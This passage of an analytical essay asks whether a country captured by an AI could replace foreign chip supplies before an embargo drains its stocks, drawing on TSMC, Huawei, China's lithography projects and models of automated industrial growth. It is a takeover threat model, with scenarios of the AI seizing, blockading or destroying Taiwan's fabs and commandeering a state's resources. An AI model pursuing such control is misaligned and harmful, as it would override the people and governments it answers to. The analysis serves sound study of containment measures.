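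Most embargoes have not led the target to start a war. Cuba, Rhodesia and South Africa lived under trade restrictions for years without attacking the Western powers that imposed them. Rhodesian forces did repeatedly raid neighbouring Mozambique, which sheltered guerrillas and had joined the sanctions in 1976. When Arab oil producers cut off the United States in 1973, American officials discussed seizing oilfields but did not do so. China has not attacked Taiwan in the four years since the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips.

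These cases are reassuring about sanctions in general, but less so about sanctions on a captured great power. Cuba and Rhodesia were too weak to defeat the Western powers restricting their trade, and Rhodesia could get oil through South Africa. The Arab embargo lasted only about five months. China could still buy many chips and machines. Japan was unusual because it faced an almost complete cutoff of a vital import, had the forces to seize a new source and thought its chances would soon get worse. A captured China or United States might meet all three conditions, while a captured Netherlands would meet only the first and perhaps the third.

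### Seizing or destroying Taiwan's fabs

Taiwan's fabs would be an obvious target, but an invader could not run them for long without foreign suppliers. TSMC's chairman told CNN in 2022 that an invasion would leave its factories inoperable, because they need constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML and TSMC could disable the most advanced machines remotely. Engineers might flee, refuse to work or sabotage the equipment. A captured China that took the fabs intact could still finish some of the wafers already in production, but it would need high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to turn them into complete AI processors.

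Oilfields are much easier to use after a conquest. They already contain the oil, and a country with ordinary drilling equipment can often repair the wells.

A blockade might achieve more than an invasion. Because Taiwan stores little gas, a captured China could stop the tankers and offer to let them through in exchange for processors. The fabs would stay intact and their engineers would keep working. Outside states would have to decide whether to keep supplying Taiwan while it made chips for the AI.

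If the AI couldn't use the fabs, it could still gain by destroying them. Suppose this cut the growth of outside states' hardware from 100 percent a year to 20 percent, while the captured country still got no new chips and its compute shrank by 9 percent a year. After four years, the ratio of its compute to theirs would be 0.91⁴/1.2⁴, or about 33 percent, of the starting ratio, compared with 4 percent if the fabs had kept running.

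Even with the fabs destroyed, a captured China would have only about 4 percent as much compute as the outside states. A captured United States would have about 85 percent as much, compared with about 11 percent if the fabs survived. The country with the most chips would therefore gain the most from stopping everyone else's production. The United States might also have less fighting to do near other suppliers, because more than 80,000 American troops are already stationed in Japan and South Korea, although those troops might refuse to obey.

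## How fast countries have moved chipmaking home so far

The fifth premise is that a captured country would take longer to replace its foreign supplies than its stocks would last. No country has replaced all the foreign supplies it needs for advanced chips, but the United States and China have both spent years moving more chipmaking home. The United States has had help from foreign companies, above all TSMC, while China has worked without some of the best machines because other governments block their sale. A captured country would get less help than either, although its government could spend more and ignore permits and protests.

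### Four stages that headlines confuse

News reports often describe very different achievements as a country "making" a chip or a machine. An embargoed country would need to reach the last of these four stages.

| Stage | What it requires | Example in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | The thing works in a laboratory | China's EUV machine |
| First production | A company delivers a few, and customers test them | China's immersion DUV machines |
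| High-volume production | A factory makes large numbers that work, month after month | TSMC's 4-nanometre chips in Arizona |
| Production without foreign tools or materials | Domestic firms supply every step | No advanced chip in any country |

The gaps between stages can be long. ASML had a working EUV prototype in 2001, but chipmakers did not sell chips made with EUV until 2019. The Netherlands has still not reached the last stage, because ASML buys its optics and lasers from Germany.

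### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in 2020. The fab took more than four years to reach high-volume production, which began in late 2024, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). Apple expects to get more than 100 million chips from it in 2026.

| Arizona fab | Process | Start of production planned in 2022 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
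| First | N4 (4 nanometres) | 2024 | In high volume since late 2024 |
| Second | N3 (3 nanometres) | 2026 | High volume due in the second half of 2027 |
| Third | N2 and A16 (2 and 1.6 nanometres) | None | High volume due by the end of the decade |
| Fourth | N2 and A16 (2 and 1.6 nanometres) | None | Site preparation had begun by July |
| Fifth | None announced | None | Construction began on 4 December |

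The dates planned in 2022 come from a TSMC press release (TSMC, 2022). The company struggled to find enough skilled people to install its machines, and workers complained about safety and management. It postponed the first fab to 2025 and the second to 2027 or 2028 (Fortune, 2024). Both schedules later improved, so official targets can be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic.

Much work remains after a fab's structure is finished. TSMC completed the structure of its second Arizona fab in 2025 but planned to start moving in equipment only in the last quarter of 2026, according to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026). It then has to install and adjust the machines and raise the yield, while its customers check that their designs work on the new line. The fab will have taken about five years from the start of construction to high-volume production.

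TSMC builds faster in Taiwan than in Arizona. Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company planned another 3-nanometre fab in Tainan, Taiwan, with production due in the first half of 2028, less than two years later. The comparison is slightly unfair to Arizona, since a company can deliberately slow a project when demand is weak, and Tainan already has suppliers and experienced workers nearby. But a captured country would be starting new industries without those suppliers and workers, so Arizona is probably the better guide.

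TSMC's Arizona fab is two process generations behind its fabs in Taiwan, which make 3-nanometre chips in quantity and have moved on to 2 nanometres. This lag only partly limits the fab's usefulness for AI, because Nvidia designed its Blackwell processors for a 4-nanometre process and the fab has made some of them. Nvidia's newer Rubin processors need a 3-nanometre process. Intel also makes its most advanced chips in Arizona, but it could not make Nvidia's existing designs.

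### What American factories still import

A finished Blackwell wafer from Arizona still needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging to become AI chips, and the United States relies mainly on Asia for both. TSMC began early construction work on its first Arizona packaging plant only in 2026 and, according to GeekRadar, has not specified when the plant will handle particular chips. Amkor, an American packaging company, is building another plant nearby and has aimed to start production in early 2028.

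Memory is on a similar schedule. At the end of 2025, Micron expected the first wafers from its new Idaho fab in mid-2027 and output from its planned New York site in about 2030. SK Hynix has planned to package HBM in Indiana from 2028, but that plant would depend on memory chips from South Korea. If these projects stay on schedule, the United States could assemble complete AI chips at home in moderate numbers by about 2028.

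Even then, the United States would depend on imported machines and materials. The Arizona fabs print their chips with ASML's machines and use Japanese photoresist. Moving the final factory to Arizona protects the United States from a blockade of Taiwan but would do much less to protect a captured United States from a Dutch and Japanese embargo.

### China's DUV machines

China has made more progress than the United States towards making its own lithography machines, because it has had more reason to try. In July 2026 Reuters reported that a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, had begun mass production of immersion deep ultraviolet machines. The company planned to build about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026).

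"Mass production" overstates Aishengna's output so far. *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reports that the company had delivered its first five machines by the end of July. Chipmakers were starting to test them for 28-nanometre chips, a generation that TSMC introduced in 2011. ASML makes about 130 machines a year, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026).

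Analysts at JP Morgan pointed out that getting a few machines to work does not make them fit for high-volume manufacturing. A fab also needs speed, reliability over thousands of wafers, and good overlay, which is the precise printing of each pattern on top of the last. Overlay matters most for the chips an AI would want, because making a 7-nanometre chip with DUV light requires exposing some layers several times, and small alignment errors add up. A machine that passes its tests at 28 nanometres may therefore be too inaccurate for AI processors.

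If China's output doubled every year after 2027, it would make 160 machines in 2030, more than ASML makes now. But earlier Chinese forecasts for DUV were too optimistic. In 2020, Chinese media expected the toolmaker SMEE to deliver a 28-nanometre immersion machine within about two years. The first deliveries took about six years and came from Aishengna, which had absorbed teams from SMEE and a newer startup.

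### The Chinese EUV project

In December 2025 Reuters revealed that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had built an EUV prototype. Its builders included former ASML engineers working under false names, according to Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025). They used parts from older ASML machines, available second-hand. StratNews Global reports that the prototype followed six years of government effort and that Huawei coordinates the many firms and research institutes involved.

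The government wants the prototype to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. By August 2026 it had made none, according to James. The mirrors are one of the greatest difficulties because Chinese firms cannot yet match Carl Zeiss's precision, according to TechRepublic's *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’*. Salvaged parts can help engineers learn how a machine works, but nobody can equip many fabs with them.

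In October 2026, the Chinese startup Langdao Silex showed an EUV light source with an output of just over 15 watts. The company, which grew out of a laboratory at Tsinghua University, says 90 percent of the components are domestic and expects to commercialise the source in three to five years, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*.

ASML's production machines have used light sources of about 250 watts since around 2018, and its newest ones use more. The power of the source limits how fast an EUV machine can print, so a machine that normally prints 150 wafers an hour would print roughly ten at 15 watts. ASML's first trial machines ran at about 10 watts in 2011, and it demonstrated 250 watts in 2017. Judging by that precedent, the startup's schedule is ambitious but not absurd for the source alone. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source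 debuts at 15W*, names long-term stability as another major problem, and a complete machine also needs mirrors, stages that move the wafer and mask, and software that coordinates them.

South Korean specialists are much less optimistic than Chinese officials and doubt that China can develop a commercially viable EUV machine within ten years, according to Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*. Ahn Jin-ho, who studies EUV at Hanyang University, suspects China's announcements are partly meant to persuade the United States that its export controls are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University adds that state-funded researchers have to show results and can attract more money by publicising a prototype. Ahn notes that the South Korean company Esol could also truthfully say it had built an EUV source and printed a pattern with it, though this would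 mean little for commercial production.

The two views concern different stages, so they conflict less than they appear to. The Chinese target is for a prototype to produce working chips, while the South Koreans are talking about a machine that a chipmaker would choose to buy. A captured country would need something in between, and could accept slow, unreliable machines that wasted many wafers if it could build enough of them. An embargoed government may therefore need less than ten years, but it almost certainly couldn't make chips in quantity by 2028.

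ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in April 2025 that China would need "many, many years" to develop EUV, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China's Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine*. The prototype came to light eight months later. Fouquet may still be right about commercial machines, but outsiders evidently knew little about the project's progress, and they would probably know even less about a similar project inside a captured country.

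### Chinese AI chips and the memory they need

China already makes AI processors in large numbers. Huawei, its leading designer of them, will produce about 1.5 million in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. Each is much weaker than Nvidia's current chips, so together they provide as much compute as 880,000 of Nvidia's older H100s. Nvidia's own output in 2026 is equivalent to about 23 million H100s, or roughly 25 times as much, as Somala and Bye (2026) put it in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*

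Many of these "Chinese" chips have foreign parts. Epoch AI estimates where Huawei gets the memory for each type:

| Huawei chip | Made in 2026 | Source of its memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory of a kind that China can make |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

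Only about a sixth of the chips use Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and some were built with foreign processors. Huawei bought about $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC through another company in 2024, and a teardown of Huawei's 910C chip found a TSMC processor and South Korean memory.

The HBM stockpile is the closest thing to a test of the fifth premise. Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks in the last months of 2024, just before the United States restricted HBM sales. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, after about two years. China's main memory maker, CXMT, is expanding HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to a projected 100,000 in 2028, but it started too late to fill the gap. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output in 2028 would be equivalent to just under a million H100s, about the same as in 2026, while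 Nvidia's could rise to nearly 100 million.

In this case the stock ran out before a replacement was ready, as the premise predicts, and the likely result is two years without growth. Huawei can reduce the effect by using slower memory, the kind of substitution Olson described. It does this in the 950PR, which it reserved for work where slow memory does the least harm.

Growth could resume later. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production. That is only 12 to 18 percent of Nvidia's projected output for 2028, but at least six times all the AI compute China had at the end of 2025. An embargo could therefore keep a captured China far behind without stopping its AI from growing.

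A complete embargo would make these forecasts less likely to come true, because CXMT and SMIC have equipped their factories largely with imported machines and are still buying more. China has not yet made an AI processor without foreign tools.

Huawei also hopes to get around its lack of EUV by stacking two layers of circuits in one chip, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It expects to start selling the first stacked AI processor in 2030 and wants to match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031. The bonding machines for this come mainly from EV Group of Austria and Besi of the Netherlands, and export controls do not yet cover most of them. China's share of Besi's sales rose from 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the last quarter. An embargo would end those sales, though the Chinese toolmaker Naura introduced its own bonding machine in March 2026.

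### What the gap looks like in one data centre

Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated its computing power from satellite images. They counted the cooling units on each building, calculated how much heat the units could remove, and used that to work out how much power the servers could use. They then used Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably inside.

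The result was equivalent to 81,000 H100s (range 36,000 to 141,000), or about 7 percent of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. At the production rates above, Huawei takes about five weeks to make that much compute, and Nvidia takes little more than a day.

China has plenty of electricity for Horinger, so power does not explain the difference. Almost all the chips there are 910Cs, many of which contain foreign processors and memory. The centre would probably be much smaller if China had only its own parts to use. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the centre will reach 141,000 H100 equivalents in early 2028, only about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now.

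### Why replacement is slow

Construction is the most visible cause of delay, but other causes usually last longer. TSMC normally needs about two years to build and equip a fab in Asia, according to TechPowerUp, and it expected its first Arizona fab to take at least two and a half.

A chipmaker usually has to order its most advanced tools a year or more before it needs them, even when a supplier already makes them. An embargoed country would have to develop the tools, test them and build enough of them before it could equip a fab, so delays that normally overlap would follow one after another.

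A new fab then has to raise its yield. Engineers often estimate the share of chips without a defect as

Y = e^(−*AD*)

where *A* is the area of the chip and *D* is the average number of defects per unit of area. Large chips suffer most, because each is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI gives the example of a phone processor of 137 square millimetres with a yield of 70 percent. At the same defect rate, an AI processor of 800 square millimetres would have a yield of only 12 percent. Halving the defects would raise the phone chip's yield to 84 percent and the AI chip's to 35 percent.

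A country can therefore be good at making phone chips and still waste most of its AI processors. Huawei responded by shrinking the pieces of silicon in its AI chips from about 665 to 400 square millimetres, which at this defect rate would raise the yield from 18 to 35 percent. Chipmakers can also sell a processor with its faulty parts switched off, so real yields are often higher than the formula's estimate.

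To reduce defects, engineers have to find their causes among hundreds of steps. Each attempt can take months because a wafer can take that long to pass through the fab. Engineers learn faster with practice, and a company with five machines in use gets much less practice than one with thousands.

Much of the skill needed to make chips is tacit, meaning that experts cannot fully write it down. The World Economic Forum's *The myth of AI sovereignty* argues that a country can move factories but not the learning that made them productive. TSMC's Arizona plant partly contradicts this, because its early yields were higher than those at the company's plants in Taiwan, according to Fortune. TSMC transferred the learning by training American engineers in Taiwan and sending experienced staff to Arizona.

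China obtained some of this knowledge by recruiting former ASML engineers. But the Shenzhen project keeps its teams apart for secrecy, and one person involved told Reuters that the teams do not know what the others are working on. A captured government might face the same choice between hiding a project and letting its engineers share what they learn.

Suppliers add to the delay because a chip needs all of them. Suppose a country lacks 30 essential inputs and has a 95 percent chance of making each one within ten years. If the chances are independent, its chance of having all 30 by then is only 0.95³⁰, or about 21 percent. A government could improve those odds by moving engineers to whichever project was furthest behind and by redesigning the chip to avoid some inputs. Production would still have to wait for the slowest project, which is one reason forecasts for single components, such as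 a light source, tend to be earlier than forecasts for the finished machine.

### What self-sufficiency was expected to cost

The best-known cost estimate dates from 2021, before the boom in AI chips. BCG, a consulting firm, estimated that giving each major region its own complete chip supply chain would require at least $1 trillion in extra upfront investment and raise chip prices by 35 to 65 percent. It also counted more than 50 points in the supply chain where one region had over 65 percent of the world market.

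BCG estimated that building enough factories in the United States to meet all domestic demand would cost more than $1 trillion over ten years, including over $400 billion in government incentives. Demand has grown enormously since that estimate, and TSMC has now committed $265 billion to Arizona alone.

A captured great power could afford such sums. One trillion dollars over ten years is about a third of 1 percent of American economic output. But an embargoed country would have nobody to buy from, which is the larger problem. The World Economic Forum article puts Chinese spending at $150 billion, some of it to copy Dutch lithography, and China still has no EUV machine in production.

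### How long replacement might take

The table gives rough time ranges, counted from the end of 2026, for the two countries with the best chance of replacing their foreign supplies. "Good enough" means an AI processor about as capable as the best of 2020 to 2022, even if it is expensive and wastes power. "Leading-edge" means one comparable to the best on sale today. The ranges are inferences from the cases above and assume human engineers working at roughly their present pace.

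| Goal | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Good-enough chips on machines already installed | Already in production, but short of HBM until about 2028 | 1 to 3 years |
| Good-enough chips on home-built machines | 4 to 8 years | 5 to 10 years |
| Leading-edge chips on home-built machines | 7 to 15 years or more | 8 to 15 years or more |

A captured United States could already make the processors on the machines it has installed. How soon it could produce complete chips depends on how quickly it could finish its packaging and memory plants or redesign the chips to use ordinary memory. It would get no further deliveries from abroad, so the half-equipped plants might never open.

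To make good-enough chips on home-built machines, China would need a year or two to prove that its DUV machines work at 28 nanometres, then more time to make them accurate enough for AI processors and build several dozen. The United States has no complete lithography machine of its own, but it makes light sources and other modules for ASML, and its etching and deposition tools are better than China's. A captured Japan could be quicker at this step than either country because Nikon and Canon already make DUV machines, but it has less experience making advanced processors.

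The range for Chinese leading-edge chips is based on the official and unofficial dates for working chips from the EUV prototype, 2028 and 2030. If China then needed five years to reach high volume, as ASML did with its main EUV platform, it would get there in 2033 or 2035. The South Korean experts' doubts suggest a date after 2036. The United States would start later but could draw on its own national laboratories, which did much of the early research on EUV.

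A country that matched today's best chips in 2035 could still be several generations behind, because TSMC aims to start high-volume production of its 1.4-nanometre process in 2028.

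## How much advanced AI could speed up replacement

The estimates of 4 to 15 years or more for making AI chips on home-built machines assume that human engineers do the work at roughly their present pace. In a captured country, an AI would direct the work and might eventually do most of it with robots. If that made replacement several times faster, the fifth premise could fail. Several researchers argue that AI could make industry grow far faster than it ever has, but their calculations mostly don't cover how a country would manage without foreign chipmaking machines.

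### How fast an automated economy could grow

The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output tables in the 1930s. They record what each industry buys from every other, such as the ore and electricity that go into aluminium and the aluminium that goes into aircraft. In 1945 Leontief used them to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he came within a couple of percentage points. Military planners adopted the method to study how quickly American industry could rearm.

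In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, applied the method to an economy in which AI and robots do all the work. Binder used 2017 tables covering about 400 American industries. At present, a country that builds many more factories soon runs out of people to staff them. Once factories can make robot workers, growth depends on how quickly the stock of factories, machines and power stations can produce more of itself.

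The Von Neumann growth rate, named after the mathematician John von Neumann, is the fastest an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output. In an economy with only one product, it is

*g* = (1 − *a* − *d*) / *b*

where *a* is the amount of the product used up in making one unit, *d* is the amount that replaces worn-out equipment, and *b* is the stock of equipment required to make one unit a year. If *a* is 0.5, *d* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.7, the growth rate is 0.57 a year and the economy doubles in about 1.2 years. With many industries, the condition becomes

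**x** = A**x** + D**x** + *g*B**x**

where **x** lists the output of each industry, and the tables A, D and B give the materials, replacements and equipment that each one needs. Solving it gives the fastest rate at which all the industries can expand together, and the mix of industries that makes this possible.

Binder finds that a fully automated American economy with that mix could double about once a year, using only 2017 methods. Construction delays lengthen the doubling time, but it stays well under two years. If people consumed half the output, the economy would double every 20 months. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of posts that sets out the model in detail, Binder estimates a doubling time of four to eight months. This would require factories to drop whatever exists only for human workers, such as offices, and to return to older methods that use more labour and less machinery.

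The present economy has a very different mix, with too many shops and houses and too few steelworks and machine-tool factories. Binder modelled the change from the present mix to the other, using a coarser table of 71 industries. In the model, output of machinery and metals doubles within months, but energy output takes years to double because power stations need so much equipment. Binder treats energy as the best single measure of the economy's size.

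| Energy output, compared with the start | Equipment used as much as it is now | Equipment used day and night |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 4 times | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 8 times | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

These figures assume that new equipment starts working as soon as someone pays for it. The 2.4 years rises to 4.1 if the equipment takes half a year to start working, and to 5.6 if it takes a full year.

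An AI would save little time by impoverishing the country's citizens. Reinvesting all output instead of half brings the first doubling forward only from 2.6 years to 2.4, because the country cannot build machine factories any faster. Tearing down houses and shops for parts saves a few months at most.

Neither the transition model nor the long-run calculation describes an embargo. The transition model assumes that the country's existing imports continue and that only growth beyond today's level must be produced domestically. The long-run calculation leaves out trade, but it assumes that domestic industry already knows how to make every product. Under that assumption, a captured United States could build EUV machines because it has an industry that makes other chipmaking tools.

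The model also starts on the day AI can do every job, so it cannot show when or whether that day will come. Someone who shared Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum said that Binder's work shows that such growth is possible but reveals very little about how likely it is. The years before full automation may matter most for a captured country, because its stocks would be running down during that time.

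### Whether chips would hold it back

In a comment on Binder's first post, one reader suggested that advanced chips might be the main bottleneck, because doubling their production every year could be hard with current technology. Binder (djbinder) replied that chips make up only a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that if chip factories take a long time to build, the economy can start more of them at once. The reader was not convinced that spending could do this for such a complex industry, but thought the bottleneck might appear at the fourth doubling instead of the first. Binder conceded that the model might miss the problem because it counts chipmaking as part of a larger industry, and planned to check.

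Their disagreement is about an economy that can already make chips. A captured country would have a harder problem, because starting ten factories at once doesn't help if nobody in the country can make the lithography machines for the first one. The small cost share that Binder cites is also poor evidence here, because gallium and some other inputs are cheap but irreplaceable.

However, the country might not need many new chips at first. Binder's central estimate is that a server with eight Nvidia H100s could replace about 130 workers, partly because it can run without breaks. According to Epoch AI, China had the equivalent of about 2 million H100s at the end of 2025, and the United States had about 14 million. At Binder's rate, if the chips were used for nothing else, China's could replace about 32 million workers and America's about 230 million, which is more than the American workforce.

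These numbers are extremely uncertain, since plausible estimates of the computing power needed to match a human brain differ by a factor of 10,000. At the highest estimate, China's chips could replace only about 325,000 people. Binder accepts that growth would slow badly if AI needed a thousand times more compute than assumed, but expects better software to solve this fairly soon. A captured United States could therefore probably run its first generations of robots on chips it already has, while a captured Netherlands or Japan would have far fewer chips available.

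Growth beyond that would depend on new chips. In a March 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, the chip analyst Dylan Patel argued that ASML would be the main limit on the growth of AI compute by 2030, even with world trade open. Web Directions' *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a summary of the interview, reports that a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips needs about 3.5 EUV machines. If that means 3.5 machines working for a year, a captured country with 35 of them could add about 10 gigawatts of chips a year. Each machine that broke down permanently would reduce that by nearly 0.3 gigawatts.

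### Older chip processes as a way out

Another reader of Binder's post asked whether the argument was really about leading-edge chips. The reader suggested that it may be hard to expand EUV lithography quickly but much easier to make more chips with older processes. If so, a captured country could avoid the hardest replacement problem.

Huawei's processors are an example of the mildest form of replacement. They are 7-nanometre chips printed without EUV, and each provides a little more than half the compute of an H100. That is good enough for an AI that needs more workers, but the fabs rely on ASML's DUV machines, so the country would still have to keep those machines running or copy them.

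If the country fell back to 28 nanometres, the generation China is now trying to make with its own machines, it would have to process about seven times as much silicon to get the same number of transistors as in Nvidia's H100, and the chips would use several times as much electricity. Nvidia's largest 28-nanometre processor, from 2015, had about 13 million transistors per square millimetre, while the H100 has nearly 100 million. Better design could recover some of the loss, since the 2015 chip was built for graphics and the AI's engineers would design chips only for AI.

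China could probably accept this trade-off, because it has plenty of electricity and many older fabs. Taiwan could not power such chips for long without imported fuel. Robots and factory equipment already use mostly older chips to control motors and sensors, so a country could automate its industry even while its AI models ran on poor hardware. Its output of steel, energy and weapons would then grow while it fell further behind in compute.

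### Three stages of industrial growth

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, divides the growth of an AI-run economy into three stages. In the first, people still do the physical work but AI directs them, for instance by watching through a phone camera and giving advice. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that workers could become about twice as productive and firms about three times as productive. If office workers who had lost their jobs also moved into manual work and doubled that workforce, physical output might rise about tenfold.

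A captured country could start this stage without imports, because its existing chips could run the AI and its people already have phones. But the tenfold figure assumes that workers cooperate, and they might not if they knew what they were working for. The figure also comes from comparing average workers and firms with the best ones. A country that has never made EUV mirrors has no leading makers of them to compare against, so the gain would be much smaller in the industries that an embargo cut off.

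In the second stage, robots replace human workers and factories build more factories. American manufacturers produce value each year equal to about half their physical capital, which suggests a doubling time of about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think round-the-clock work and better management could cut that to a year or less, compared with the six years it most recently took the number of robots in the world to double. They expect growth to keep accelerating, with the growth rate doubling after every one to five doublings in the number of robots.

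The last stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build almost anything. Guesses about how fast these machines could multiply come from biology, where fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* similarly estimated that miniature factories, with machines a fifth of the normal size, could double in about five weeks. If anything like this became possible, today's supply chains would hardly matter. But nobody has built such a system, and the AI would presumably need good laboratories and years of experiments to develop one.

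Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth of robotics and factories to start later and go more slowly than the growth of AI software. A developer can run millions of copies of a new AI model as soon as it is trained, but would need years to make millions of robots. The captured country would therefore have AI capable of excellent engineering well before it had the factories to build the designs.

According to Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, faster progress in chip technology would most likely involve the United States together with Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, while an acceleration of the whole industrial economy might favour China and the Gulf states, which have strong industry and looser rules. If an AI captured any country in the first group, an embargo would break up that group, but an embargo on a captured China would leave most of its industrial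 base intact. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and William MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states might lose the race to develop AI and still win the industrial one. An AI in control of a government could use the powers of an authoritarian state to move land, labour and electricity to its own projects.

### What intelligence can hurry

Moving chipmaking home is slow partly because the engineering is difficult and partly because physical processes take time. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* suggests that AI could do the work of process, equipment and yield engineers 100 to 1,000 times faster and train technicians quickly. Chipmakers would still have to wait for their machines to be built. ASML produces about 65 EUV systems a year, and buyers wait 12 to 18 months for one, partly because ASML's suppliers have limited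 capacity.

Binder's series makes a similar distinction. It assumes that AI would remove the time spent on permits and paperwork and cut most physical delays to the shortest anyone has achieved. But it keeps minimum times for some processes, including hardening concrete, curing furnace linings and raising a new fab's yield.

| Cause of delay | What AI could shorten | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
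| Designing a lithography machine | Most of the calculation and drawing | Building prototypes and finding out why they fail |
| Recovering know-how held abroad | Studying captured machines, documents and local engineers' experience | Learning skills that nobody wrote down |
| Reducing defects | Choosing better tests and finding patterns in the results | Processing each batch of wafers |
| Training technicians | Teaching, and guiding people as they work | Practice on machines the country may not have |
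| Building a fab | Planning, permits and shift changes | Hardening concrete, then fitting and adjusting equipment |
| Making the tools | Scheduling and redesigning scarce parts | Machining, polishing and assembling them |

The line between the two kinds of delay can move. Advanced wafers take about 90 days to process, and Binder assumes that AI could cut this to 30. If human engineers needed ten consecutive trials to fix a fault, they would take two and a half years at 90 days each. An AI running the same trials at 30 days each would take ten months, or four months if it needed only four trials. Much of the benefit of intelligence comes from needing fewer experiments, but even an AI would need some in a process with hundreds of steps and unknown sources of contamination.

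Some lead times are long mostly because of queues. A large power transformer takes about three months to make, but customers wait years for one. A captured government could put itself at the front of any queue inside its borders, but it could not speed up delivery of a part that only Carl Zeiss makes.

Delays also weaken the effect of better technology on growth. In a simplified version of Binder's model, the growth rate satisfies

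*g* = *k* × e^(−*gL*)

where *k* is the output that a unit of equipment produces each year and *L* is the delay before that output becomes working equipment. With no delay, doubling *k* halves the time in which the economy doubles. With a two-year delay, raising *k* from 1 to 2 shortens it only from 1.6 years to 1.2. An embargoed country that has to develop its tools before building its fabs is close to this second case.

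### The race between stocks and replacement

Suppose the country's stocks last four years, and human engineers would need 12 years to replace what it has lost. Both numbers are illustrative, but 12 years is within the range given earlier for leading-edge chips. After four years, ordinary failures would have destroyed nearly a third of the country's AI chips. To avoid a shortage, AI must make replacement more than three times as fast (12/4). The table shows the speedup needed for other values of both numbers.

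| Time to replace at human speed | Stocks last 1 year | 2 years | 4 years | 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 8 times faster | 4 times | 2 times | No speed-up needed |
| 12 years | 12 times | 6 times | 3 times | 1.5 times |
| 20 years | 20 times | 10 times | 5 times | 2.5 times |

China has a two-year stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory, but Chinese production will probably take about four years to replace it, so replacing it twice as fast would have closed the gap.

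If AI made engineering much faster, waiting for physical steps would soon take up most of the remaining time, so even a threefold speed-up of those steps would matter. The next table splits the 12 years into engineering and physical steps, with the engineering done 100 times faster by AI. In the last column, the physical steps also go three times faster, which is roughly what Binder assumes for starting up heavy industrial plants and for most production cycles.

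| Engineering's share of the 12 years | Replacement time if only engineering speeds up | If physical steps also go three times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 6.1 years | 2.1 years |
| Two thirds | 4.1 years | 1.4 years |
| Nine tenths | 1.3 years | 0.5 years |

If only engineering speeds up, the country misses its four-year deadline in the first two rows, and making the AI 1,000 times faster instead of 100 would hardly help. If the physical work can speed up too, the country meets the deadline in every row. The half-year figure is implausibly short, since even the fastest builders need about that long for the factory alone. Still, judging by the table, the outcome seems to depend less on how clever the AI is than on how much of the 12 years is waiting, which no one has measured for EUV machines.

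AI's speed would also change during the embargo. Suppose replacement starts at human speed and the pace doubles every year as the AI improves and gets more robots. The country would then finish 12 years' work in 3.2 years, and 20 years' work in 3.9. If the pace doubled only every two years, the same tasks would take 4.7 and 6.0 years. With fast enough acceleration, the initial estimate of how long the work would take makes little difference to when it is finished. But this assumes that the physical steps keep getting faster too. If those steps took at least five years, a four-year stock would run out before replacement was finished.

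Ending the shortage would not immediately restore the country's position. In the earlier example, its compute relative to outside states fell to 4 percent of the starting ratio after four years. If it then began making chips and doubled its compute every six months, while the outside states still doubled theirs every year, it would need more than another four and a half years to return to the starting ratio.

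Outside states would probably have capable AI too, and they would already own the Dutch, Japanese and Taiwanese factories that the captured country was trying to copy. AI that could recreate ASML in three years should also be able to help ASML build many more machines in that time. As Binder points out, a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. The faster AI makes industry grow, the larger the lead outside states gain from each year of delay, provided they are willing to automate at the same pace. They might reasonably hesitate to do so after seeing an AI take over a country.

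### Accepting the loss

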